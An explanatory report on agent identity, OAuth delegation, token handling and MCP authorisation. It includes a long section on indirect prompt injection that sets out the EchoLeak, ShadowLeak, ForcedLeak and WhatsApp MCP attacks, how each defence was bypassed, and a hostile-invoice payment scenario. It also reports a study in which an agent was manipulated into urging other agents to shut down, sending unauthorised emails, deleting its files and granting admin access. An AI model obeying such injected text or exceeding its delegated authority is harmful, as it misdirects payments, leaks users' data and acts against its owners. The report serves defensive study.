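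Such details seem better recorded as attributes than as part of the identifier. If the identifier included the model version, services would no longer recognize the assistant after each upgrade, and someone would have to rewrite the rules at every service it uses. As an attribute, the version is still available to services that need it and to investigators afterwards. A fingerprint of the standing instructions would similarly reveal an unauthorized addition. The model itself is harder to vouch for. If it runs on its developer's servers, the company's platform can attest which model the harness is set to request, but not which model produces the response.

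### Agents outside a company's control

All of this assumes a competently run platform that the service has reason to trust. A shopper's agent on a home laptop has no such platform. The shop has little or no control over how that agent identifies itself, and if the shopper has shared a password with it, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent authenticators that could be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

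Many websites try to block all automated visitors, but this would shut out agents that customers have sent. Industry coalitions made this point in comments described in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They want standards that cryptographically tie an agent to the person who authorised it, so that a shop can distinguish customers, their agents and hostile bots. Such a tie could reduce privacy by letting services connect one person's activities.

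If the accounts assistant called a supplier's system directly, the supplier would have to trust Dana's employer to run its SPIRE server properly, guard its signing keys and register only the right programs. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on a different architecture, argued under NIST's August post that these dependencies accumulate as agents from several organisations work together, and that many of them are hidden under existing identity standards. The argument suits Hushmesh's business, but its first half is hard to dispute, because anyone who accepts a certificate is trusting the organisation that issued it.

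### NIST's project

The US government has so far mostly collected views. NIST published its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, how an organisation should identify its agents and what metadata an agent's identity must contain. Both questions are still in dispute at the IETF. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference talk on what NIST had learned from them.

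NIST has since released a summary of the comments, and its August post also draws on them. The post covers five practices that worry NIST: sharing credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, running agents on local user accounts, and relying too much on people to approve each step. NIST's advice to companies is close to the IETF draft's. Agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them, and SPIFFE and OAuth already provide much of what this requires. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

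*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the next post in the series, came out on 27 October. Booth and three colleagues move from bad habits to design principles, and their title uses the same term as the IETF draft. These blog posts aren't binding, but the project NIST is planning could still matter a good deal. It would demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents, and companies tend to copy a worked example sooner than they read a specification.

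NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, now calls the project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". The page describes the same agents as before, and the concept paper still has "AI" in its title.

### A genuine program with someone else's instructions

Suppose the company has set up its accounts assistant properly, with its own identifier, an hourly certificate and a harness that the platform has checked. The assistant then reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay ten times the amount due, and the model requests that payment. The harness connects to the payment service with a valid certificate, and the service correctly identifies the caller as the accounts assistant.

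No part of the identity system has failed. The invoice changed the text in the context window but not the software, so attestation would give the same result before and after. Renewing the certificate every minute wouldn't help either. Flanagan observes that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. It reveals even less for an agent than for ordinary software, because the accounts assistant's code permits any payment that its tool accepts.

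In a June post to the WIMSE mailing list, Bu (2026) suggested separating the part of an agent that uses credentials from the part that plans in natural language. If prompt injection misdirects the planner, the credential-using part still has a narrower job and enforces its own policy. In the accounts assistant, that part could refuse to sign a request for the inflated payment. To do so, it would need information about what Dana had authorised, which the certificate does not contain.

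## How an agent is given authority to act for someone

Dana's employer allows her to schedule payments. When the accounts assistant schedules one, its certificate proves which program is calling, but the payment service must also determine whose permission the assistant is using. There are three ways to arrange this.

With impersonation, the assistant presents itself as Dana, and the service can't tell them apart. With delegation, the assistant gives its own name and names Dana as the person whose authority it is using. An agent can also act on its own authority, without naming a user.

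| Arrangement | Whose permissions count | Who appears in the service's records | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana's | Dana | An older service that has accounts only for people |
| Delegation | Those that Dana and the assistant both have | The assistant, acting for Dana | Work that a particular person asked for |
| Own authority | The assistant's | The assistant | Jobs without a user, such as a nightly search for duplicate invoices |

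The assistant can impersonate Dana without sharing her password if the company issues the harness a token that names only her. The company can limit the token to a few operations and cancel it without affecting her login. But, as with a shared login, the payment service's records wouldn't show which payments were hers and which were the assistant's.

Acting on its own authority is risky once an agent starts taking requests from people. Suppose the agent that searches for duplicates can read every supplier's bank details, and the company lets all its staff ask it questions. An intern who isn't allowed to see those details could get them by asking, because the supplier database checks only the agent's permissions. Delegation prevents this if the service requires every operation to pass three tests:

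allowed operations = Dana's permissions ∩ the assistant's permissions ∩ the token's scope

The scope is the set of operations that the token permits.

### The OAuth consent flow

People usually delegate to a program through OAuth, the standard behind the pages that ask whether an app may read your calendar. Kasselman and colleagues recommend its authorisation code flow for agents that act for a user. The flow depends on an authorisation server, which logs people in and issues access tokens.

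1. The harness opens Dana's browser at the authorisation server. The link contains the assistant's identifier, the scopes it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
2. Dana logs in, ideally with a passkey, which a fake website can't capture. The harness never receives her password.
3. The server displays the assistant's name and the requested scopes, and Dana approves them.
4. The server sends the browser back to the harness with an authorisation code, a short string that works only once.
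5. The harness sends this code directly to the server and authenticates itself with its own workload credential.
6. The server returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the harness can later exchange for new access tokens without asking Dana again.
7. The harness attaches the access token to each request it makes to the payment service.

Exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of the browser, where it could end up in the history or a log. An extension called PKCE protects the code too. The harness generates a secret before the first step but at first sends only its hash, a value from which nobody can work out the secret. It sends the secret itself in step 5, so someone who has copied only the code can't redeem it.

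Dana may also have to approve something after the assistant has started work. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorisation, because the authorisation server isn't involved. They suggest that the server send a request to Dana's phone instead, but admit that the existing protocol for this doesn't suit approvals in the middle of a task well.

### What a service can check in a token

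An access token is often a JSON Web Token, a set of readable fields with the authorisation server's signature. Decoded, the accounts assistant's token for the payment service might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant" },
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:read payments:schedule",
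  "exp": 1796032800
}
```

The payment service first checks the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had changed a field. It can then use each field for a separate check.

| Field | What the payment service can check |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The token comes from an authorisation server that the service trusts |
| `sub` (subject) | Dana still has permission to schedule payments herself |
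| `act` (actor) | The accounts assistant may act for her, perhaps with a lower payment limit than hers |
| `aud` (audience) | The token is for the payment service, not for the mail server |
| `scope` | The token permits scheduling a payment but not cancelling one |
| `exp` (expiry) | It is not yet 10:00 UTC on 30 November 2026, which the field gives in seconds since 1970 |

Not every token has an `act` field. After an ordinary consent flow, the agent's identifier is usually in the `client_id` field. Kasselman and colleagues require services to consider both the agent's identifier and the user's when deciding whether to allow a request.

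### Token exchange and the chain of actors

Suppose the accounts assistant has a sub-agent, the invoice checker, that compares the bank details on invoices with the supplier database. The checker runs as a separate program with its own identity. If the assistant passed its own token to the checker, the database couldn't distinguish the two programs, and the checker could do everything the token permits.

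RFC 8693, which the IETF published in January 2020, describes a way to exchange one token for another. The assistant's harness sends the authorisation server a subject token, which shows that Dana has delegated to the assistant, and an actor token, which identifies the invoice checker. It also names the service and the scope it wants. The server verifies both tokens, decides whether the checker may act for Dana at that service, and issues a new token with these fields:

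```json
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/accounts-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "suppliers.company.example",
  "scope": "suppliers:read"
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the previous one. If the harness had sent no actor token, the server might have issued a token with only Dana's name, which would be impersonation.

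RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only. The database is supposed to base its decision on Dana and the invoice checker, and it can log that the request came through the accounts assistant. The nested fields are therefore mainly useful to someone investigating the request later.

### Authority may only shrink

At each step of such a chain, the scope should be a subset of the scope before it. The security literature calls this attenuation.

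| Who holds the authority | Scope |
|---|---|
| Dana | `email:read`, `suppliers:read`, `suppliers:edit`, `payments:schedule`, `payments:cancel` |
| Accounts assistant | `email:read`, `suppliers:read`, `payments:schedule` |
| Invoice checker | `suppliers:read` |

The supplier database, at the end of the chain, allows only reading. If a hostile invoice takes control of the checker and the checker requests a token with the `payments:schedule` scope, the authorisation server should refuse, because the checker wasn't given that scope. The attacker could still get the checker to read supplier records.

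The rule works only if the server enforces it, and RFC 8693 leaves the new token's scope to the server's own policy. The rule also doesn't limit the many sub-agents that use their parent's credentials, since they never ask for a narrower token.

A sub-agent with its own permissions can defeat the rule even when no token's scope grows. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with its own valid credential. The user delegated only reading, but the sub-agent could pay because it was using its own authority.

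It may be impossible to tell whether one organisation's scope is a subset of another's. If the accounts assistant passed a task to a supplier's agent, someone would have to decide whether the supplier's `orders:amend` scope is wider or narrower than anything Dana delegated, and the two systems have no common vocabulary for comparing them.

Delegation can reveal too much even when each step in the chain properly narrows the permissions it passes on, because an agent combines what it reads. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source discloses. Checking each permission separately would not catch these inferences.

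### The principal hierarchy and the flow of information

The chain from Dana to the supplier database follows Surapani and colleagues' hierarchy of principals, which runs from the user down to the services. In their account, a task can depart from this path, since agents can also delegate to one another, split a task or merge results.

Surapani and colleagues keep a separate record of where information came from and where it can go, because information also moves up the hierarchy, as it does from the mailbox to the main agent. When the agent requests a payment, a check on authority would show that Dana delegated payments to it, but a check on information might show that a stranger's email prompted the request. The researchers want the system to run both checks before allowing the call.

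They also suggest choosing the form of delegation by risk. For low-risk reading, the agent can carry a narrow token and use it without further approval. For medium-risk actions, the service or a gateway in front of it should check both the user and the agent. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should need new approval from the user. This seems sensible for the accounts assistant, although Dana would still have to approve every payment, which is much of the work she hoped to hand over.

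The evidence for all this is thin. Surapani and colleagues call the agreement on narrowing authority at every step a "shared design intuition" among a few early sources.

### Transaction tokens

A service is often made up of several programs. The payment service might have one that checks for fraud, one that updates the ledger and one that contacts the bank. If each program passes Dana's access token to the next, an attacker who finds the token in a log can use it to start a different payment.

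Transaction tokens reduce this risk. When a request arrives, the payment service exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that is valid for one transaction and includes details such as the amount. Its internal programs pass along only this second token. An attacker who steals it can't use it for another payment or change the amount.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that also records which agents took part. Its sample token is for an agent buying 100 Microsoft shares for a user named Alice, and it expires after five minutes. The token records the agent that started the chain, the agent acting now and the number of agents so far. Each new agent should get a replacement token before it calls the next service. The issuing service may narrow the scope in the replacement but not widen it, and it can't change the user or the original `act` field. RFC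 8693 instead puts the newest agent in `act`, so a service that handles both kinds of token has to interpret that field differently for each.

Raut's extension can also include the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. If an unverified outside agent sends its request through the company's own well-protected agent, the transaction keeps the outside agent's low rating. This prevents what Raut calls identity laundering.

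The IETF's OAuth working group is developing the basic transaction token specification, but Raut's extension is an individual draft that the group has not endorsed. The draft's second revision is dated 22 May 2026 and expires on 23 November.

For the accounts assistant, a bigger limitation than the draft's status is that the payment service creates the transaction token after the request arrives. If an invoice has already caused the model to request ten times the amount due, the token will protect the inflated amount from changes.

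### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

MCP servers originally had to issue access tokens themselves. In June 2025, a change to the protocol moved that job to separate authorisation servers (Parecki, 2025), so an MCP server now only has to check tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, makes OAuth optional. It applies to servers that an agent reaches over the web, while a server running on the user's own computer gets its credentials from its local environment. On the web, the harness first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and returns the location of a document that names its authorisation server. The reply should also list the scopes the request needs. The harness then goes through the consent flow, but it must also state which MCP server the token is for, both when it asks for Dana's approval and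 when it redeems the code. An authorisation server that supports this feature binds the token to that MCP server.

An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Suppose the company also connected the accounts assistant to an outside currency converter, and a single token worked for every service the assistant used. The converter's owner, or anyone who broke into the converter, could take the token from a request and use it to schedule payments in Dana's name. If each token instead specified a single service as its audience, the payment service would reject the converter's token.

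Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers to pass on the tokens they receive. The MCP server for the supplier database, which may be a small program in front of the real database, must therefore get its own token for the database rather than forward the harness's. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the risks of forwarding tokens. The database may rely on the MCP server to have checked the token, when neither has. Its logs may attribute the request to the wrong program. Someone with a stolen token could also use the MCP server as a relay to get data out.

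A different attack exploits the user's earlier consent. It affects MCP servers that connect many clients to another company's service under a single fixed identifier. When Dana approves the connection, the other company's authorisation server stores a cookie in her browser so that she needn't approve it again. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Dana a link. If she clicks on it, her browser sends the cookie, the consent page doesn't appear, and the authorisation code goes to the attacker, who redeems it to gain access as Dana. The MCP server is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The specification requires such servers to get the user's consent for each client separately.

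The July version also covers agents that find they need more permission during a task. The harness might begin with `payments:read`. When the model tries to schedule a payment, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The harness then asks for a new token with both:

{`payments:read`} ∪ {`payments:schedule`} = {`payments:read`, `payments:schedule`}

When the harness requests new scopes, it should include the old ones so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, considers this useful for tasks that run long after the user's first request. However, it is in tension with least privilege, because the assistant's scope can keep growing with each new task until someone ends the grant, even if authority shrinks correctly from Dana to the assistant to its sub-agents.

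A poorly configured server can also make the first token too broad. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the harness asks for every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, and the protocol's documentation describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen token

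Most access tokens, including those used in the core MCP specification, are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A request with a stolen bearer token looks legitimate to the service, so protection has to come from limits on the token.

NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalised voluntary guidance on such limits on 15 September 2026, mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers. According to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026), access tokens should be valid for no more than an hour, services should reject any token without an audience, and tokens should not be written to logs. The guidance applies to the signed tokens that agents use, but NIST and CISA are still working on guidelines for the wider risks of agents' access.

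The guidance also covers the keys that authorisation servers use to sign tokens, since an attacker with a signing key can forge tokens instead of stealing them. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case in which foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen key and took more than 60,000 emails from a single government agency. NIST and CISA want the signing keys for the most sensitive systems to be replaced at least every 90 days.

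An hour is a long time for an agent that can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. The token may stay valid after the task is finished, or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues add that a permission appropriate at a task's first step may not be appropriate at its fiftieth, so they would also limit how many times an agent can use a permission and end it when the task ends.

Refresh tokens weaken the one-hour limit because a client can use them to get new access tokens for much longer. Agents with long tasks often need them. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs on users' own computers, MCP requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token every time the client uses it. The server can then detect when a thief and the real client both try to use the same one.

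A stronger measure is to bind the access token to the harness's private key, so that a token copied from a log is useless without the key. Like the workload certificate, binding doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine or a hostile email that misdirects the agent.

A service can check a signed token without contacting the authorisation server, which makes requests fast, but it may then keep accepting a cancelled token until the token expires. The service can instead check each token with the server, which requires an extra exchange. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a third method, the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets systems notify one another of events. If the company disables Dana's account or detects suspicious use of the assistant's token, it can alert the payment service, which must then stop accepting the token "without undue delay". This works only if the systems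 subscribe to the same signals and someone notices the problem.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to answer potential customers. Many of these companies had used OAuth to connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks confirmed that the attackers had obtained some of their data.

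Salesloft, Drift's owner, traced the theft to its own systems. The attackers had been in its GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens customers had granted. They searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud.

The attackers didn't need prompt injection or any contact with Drift's language model. Customers had approved Drift's access, and Salesforce received valid tokens. One break-in exposed hundreds of companies because Drift held tokens for all of them.

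Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the exports began. A one-hour limit on access tokens would have made little difference if the attackers also had refresh tokens. Binding the tokens to a key might have stopped the attackers, unless the key was in the same cloud environment as the tokens. Okta used a simpler restriction to block an attempt on its Salesforce account. It accepted connections only from expected network addresses.

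### A scope names an operation, a task has a purpose

Suppose the paper merchant is owed 1,240 euros. The accounts assistant's token permits `payments:schedule`, which covers a payment of 12,400 euros as well as one of 1,240. Both requests would have the same subject, actor, audience and scope. Dana wanted the assistant to pay this invoice, but she approved scheduling payments in general.

OAuth can express more than that. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client ask for permission with structured details, which for this payment might be:

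```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "recipient": "paper-merchant",
  "max_amount": "1240.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "pay_by": "2026-12-04"
}
```

A payment service that enforced these details would reject the request for 12,400 euros. But someone has to fill them in, and Dana only asked the assistant to pay the invoices due this week. She may not have read the invoices. Kasselman and colleagues call a request like hers a mission and expect a planning step to translate it into specific permissions before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not cover how to do this.

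Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from the wording of a task. They warn that the wording may be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader permission than the user intended.

For the paper merchant, the company could take the maximum from the purchase order Dana approved when she ordered the paper, since the supplier can't edit that order. An electricity bill or an emergency repair has no purchase order, so the assistant would have to take the amount from the invoice, which an attacker may have written.

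## How text an agent reads can take control of its actions

An attacker who writes an invoice can include instructions as well as a false amount, and the model may follow those instructions as though they came from Dana. This is prompt injection, which security researchers divide into direct and indirect forms.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types instructions into the system, usually to make a chatbot ignore its developer's rules or reveal its standing instructions. Perez and Ribeiro described both aims in 2022, when researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the user.

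*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that someone else's system will later read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker needs no account on that system and never contacts it. One of the targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Bing Chat followed instructions on the page that were invisible to the user.

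An attacker can publish such text and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to a chosen victim, or trick people into pasting it into their chatbot. The text can contain just a short instruction for the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves little for a filter to detect. Greshake and colleagues also expected worms that spread when an email assistant reads a hostile message and sends copies to other people.

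### One sequence of tokens

Databases once had a similar problem. A customer could type part of a database command into the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the text never becomes part of the command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that checks of this kind don't work reliably for prompts, because natural language has no fixed structure to check against.

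A language model also has no separate channel for commands. The labels that the accounts assistant's harness adds are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token, and no step in that calculation checks whether the author of a sentence is allowed to give orders. Training can make a model tend to give some labels more weight, but the software does not enforce this as a rule.

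Maiti, who runs a security firm, argues in *Caging the Agents* (2026) that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" in a context window, which would make prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. The wording is a little too strong, since models often do tell the two apart. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of live agents, reports that one agent rejected more than a dozen variations of an attack based on fake authority tags and role-play. But an attacker can reword a failed attack and try again, and a model that often tells instructions from data may still fail on the next version.

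Invoices make the distinction harder because the assistant is supposed to act on some of their contents. The amount, the due date and the account number are data, but they determine the payment. "Please pay within 14 days" is a legitimate instruction. If the assistant ignored everything in an email that looked like an instruction, it would miss things Dana wants it to consider. It has to reject only the text that would change the job she gave it, and nobody can list all such text in advance.

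### A supplier's email that redirects a payment

Suppose an attacker breaks into the paper merchant's mailbox and sends Dana's company an invoice for the 1,240 euros it really owes. The attachment also contains white text on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that the merchant has changed banks, supplies a new account number, and gives a reason to disregard the one on file. If Dana opened the invoice, she would see only the ordinary part.

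Dana asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices. The harness fetches the email and extracts the attachment's text, in which the white passage looks like the rest. The model then requests the merchant's record, which has the correct account number. Its context window now holds two account numbers and an explanation for using the attacker's. The model may not act on the explanation, but if it does, it requests a payment of 1,240 euros to the attacker's account on Friday.

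| Check | Why the attack passes |
|---|---|
| The company's mail filter examines the sender and the attachment | The email comes from the merchant's real mailbox and contains no malicious software |
| The mail server examines the assistant's token | The token permits `email:read` |
| The supplier database examines the token | The token permits `suppliers:read` |
| The payment service examines the harness's certificate | The caller is the accounts assistant |
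| The payment service examines the token | Dana delegated payments to the assistant, and the token is current, meant for this service and includes `payments:schedule` |
| The payment service examines the request | The account exists, the amount is a normal one and the date is in the future |

The payment service schedules the payment. The model then tells Dana that the payment to the paper merchant will go out on Friday, which is the message she expected. She could still cancel it before then, but she has no reason to check it.

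Authentication succeeds at every step because every credential is genuine, and no check covers whose words led the model to choose that account number. Surapani and colleagues describe this as text from the bottom layer of the principal hierarchy gaining the authority of the human at the top. They therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of the model.

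People also fall for false bank details. But an employee who reads that a supplier has changed banks can phone the supplier to check, and the attacker has to persuade the employee with text the employee can see.

### The confused deputy

The accounts assistant in this example is a confused deputy, like the MCP server that an attacker could trick into giving away a user's access. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company whose customers shared its computers.

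One of the programs was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there, but the same directory held the billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission, not the user's.

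Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Making the compiler check for the billing file by name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use.

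Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

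The problem is harder to fix in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler used separate pieces of code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The model produces its payment request as one piece of text, with no record of how much Dana's message or the invoice contributed to it. Giving the assistant a payment capability wouldn't help by itself, because the assistant could use it no matter which text prompted the request.

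### What autonomy adds

A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead the reader, who may notice that something is wrong. An agent reads far more text that its user has never seen. The accounts assistant, for example, opens whatever suppliers have sent, and each tool call may bring in more outside text.

After a successful injection, the agent uses its tools to do what the attacker wants. Greshake and colleagues observed that the attacker may not need to spell out the steps, because a model given only a goal can work them out. A more capable agent can therefore be more useful to an attacker as well as to its owner. People also check an agent's work less often than a chatbot's. Someone using a chatbot reads each reply before acting on it, but Dana sees one message after the assistant has finished.

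An injection can persist in an agent's memory after the task ends. Suppose the company lets the assistant keep notes about suppliers, and the hostile invoice causes it to record the attacker's account number as the merchant's new one. Even if someone later deletes the email, the note remains, and the assistant may use it next month to pay a genuine invoice into the attacker's account.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) considers such delayed attacks one of the main differences between agents and plain language models. Another is that actions an agent is permitted to take individually can cause harm in combination. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting beyond a single session, so there is little basis for estimating how well such attacks work. The survey begins with three "production incidents",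 including one in which a document corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. Chu gives no company or date for it, so it is better read as a scenario.

### Email and documents: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using their email and files. It can read whatever the employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that information by sending the employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak.

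The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved the hostile email along with other material. The email's instructions caused Copilot to collect sensitive details and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attackers used the image to get the data out. The chat window automatically requested the image from that address, and the request carried the stolen details to the attackers' server.

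Microsoft had defences at several of these points, and Reddy and Gujral explain how the researchers got past each one:

- A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text. The researchers worded the email as a business request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It missed a less common way of writing them.
- The chat window loaded images only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request.

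The email also directed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee might have seen nothing stranger than a broken image.

EchoLeak was a demonstration that Aim Security reported privately. Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025, and both companies made EchoLeak public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked this way. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, which is misleading if it suggests a real theft. They report that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content.

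*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

The same analysis describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that contained that information. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or employer. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This was also a demonstration, with no known victims.

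### Web forms and records: ForcedLeak

Text from outside becomes harder to recognise once it is in a company's own database. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and turns each submission into a record of a potential customer, or lead. Anyone can fill in the form, and its description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which is plenty of room for instructions.

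Noma Security showed how an attack could work if the company also used Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. An attacker submits the form with instructions in the description. When an employee later asks the agent to process new leads, the agent reads the record and carries out both the employee's request and the attacker's. It searches the customer database for information on other leads and sends what it finds to an outside server through an image address, as in EchoLeak.

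The Salesforce software allowed such requests only to approved domains. One of these had expired, however, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Noma named its attack ForcedLeak, and it had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) dates the enforcement to 8 September. Noma published its findings later that month, describing a possible attack rather than an actual theft.

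The fix blocks data from leaving, but a stranger can still write instructions into the form, and the model may still follow them. Salesforce acknowledged this by describing the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The list would do little against an instruction whose harm stays inside the company, such as one to change a customer's record.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

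An attacker who supplies one of an agent's tools can put instructions in the tool's description, without waiting for the agent to read an email or a record. The harness puts every tool's description into the context window, even if the model never uses the tool.

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, connected the coding program Cursor to two MCP servers. One was a legitimate server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a single tool that returned a random fact. The user approved this tool after seeing a harmless description of it.

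The next time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description, and Cursor didn't alert the user to the change. The new description contained instructions to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier conversations. The agent followed them without ever calling the tool that returned facts. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have prevented the attack, because it relied only on the description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent it either, because the agent had legitimate access to the messages.

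Cursor did ask the user to confirm the outgoing message, but this gave little protection. The confirmation window showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the stolen conversations were so far to the right that the user would have had to scroll to find them. The only part of the message visible without scrolling was a short greeting.

Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions. The original wording failed, so the researchers changed it to resemble the end of a message record and the start of something new. This version got the agent to reveal the user's contacts. The researchers suggest that this attack was harder because training may lead models to give tool output less weight than tool descriptions.

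Both experiments were demonstrations, and Invariant Labs did not report a vendor fix for either. A program like Cursor could prevent the silent change by keeping a copy of the description the user approved and asking for approval again when the server sends a different one. That wouldn't protect a user who approved a hostile description or one who received the hostile WhatsApp message.

### Editable files and false owners

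Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory, and put them on Discord, a group messaging service. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Some had full administrative control of their machines, and all could edit the files containing their instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

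One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord group. The document was on a public website where the researcher could edit it, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays", each with its own rules of behaviour, and reminded Ash to follow them. The rules for one holiday required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

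Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher changed the wording, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given. Eventually Ash complied with every instruction. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the group and sent emails without authorisation. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked. The memory file looked harmless throughout because it contained only a link.

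Another attack used impersonation instead of a planted document. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris, and gave Ash orders. This failed in the channel where they had already been talking, because Ash compared the permanent user IDs behind the names. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files on request and gave the researcher administrative access.

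The impersonator spoke to the agent directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection. In the new channel, authentication of the person giving the orders failed, whereas every credential in the hostile invoice case was genuine. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, but that would work only on Discord and would leave the model to compare the IDs. A harness that checked the ID before passing on a message would be harder to bypass through persuasion. The researchers offer no comparable fix for the editable constitution.

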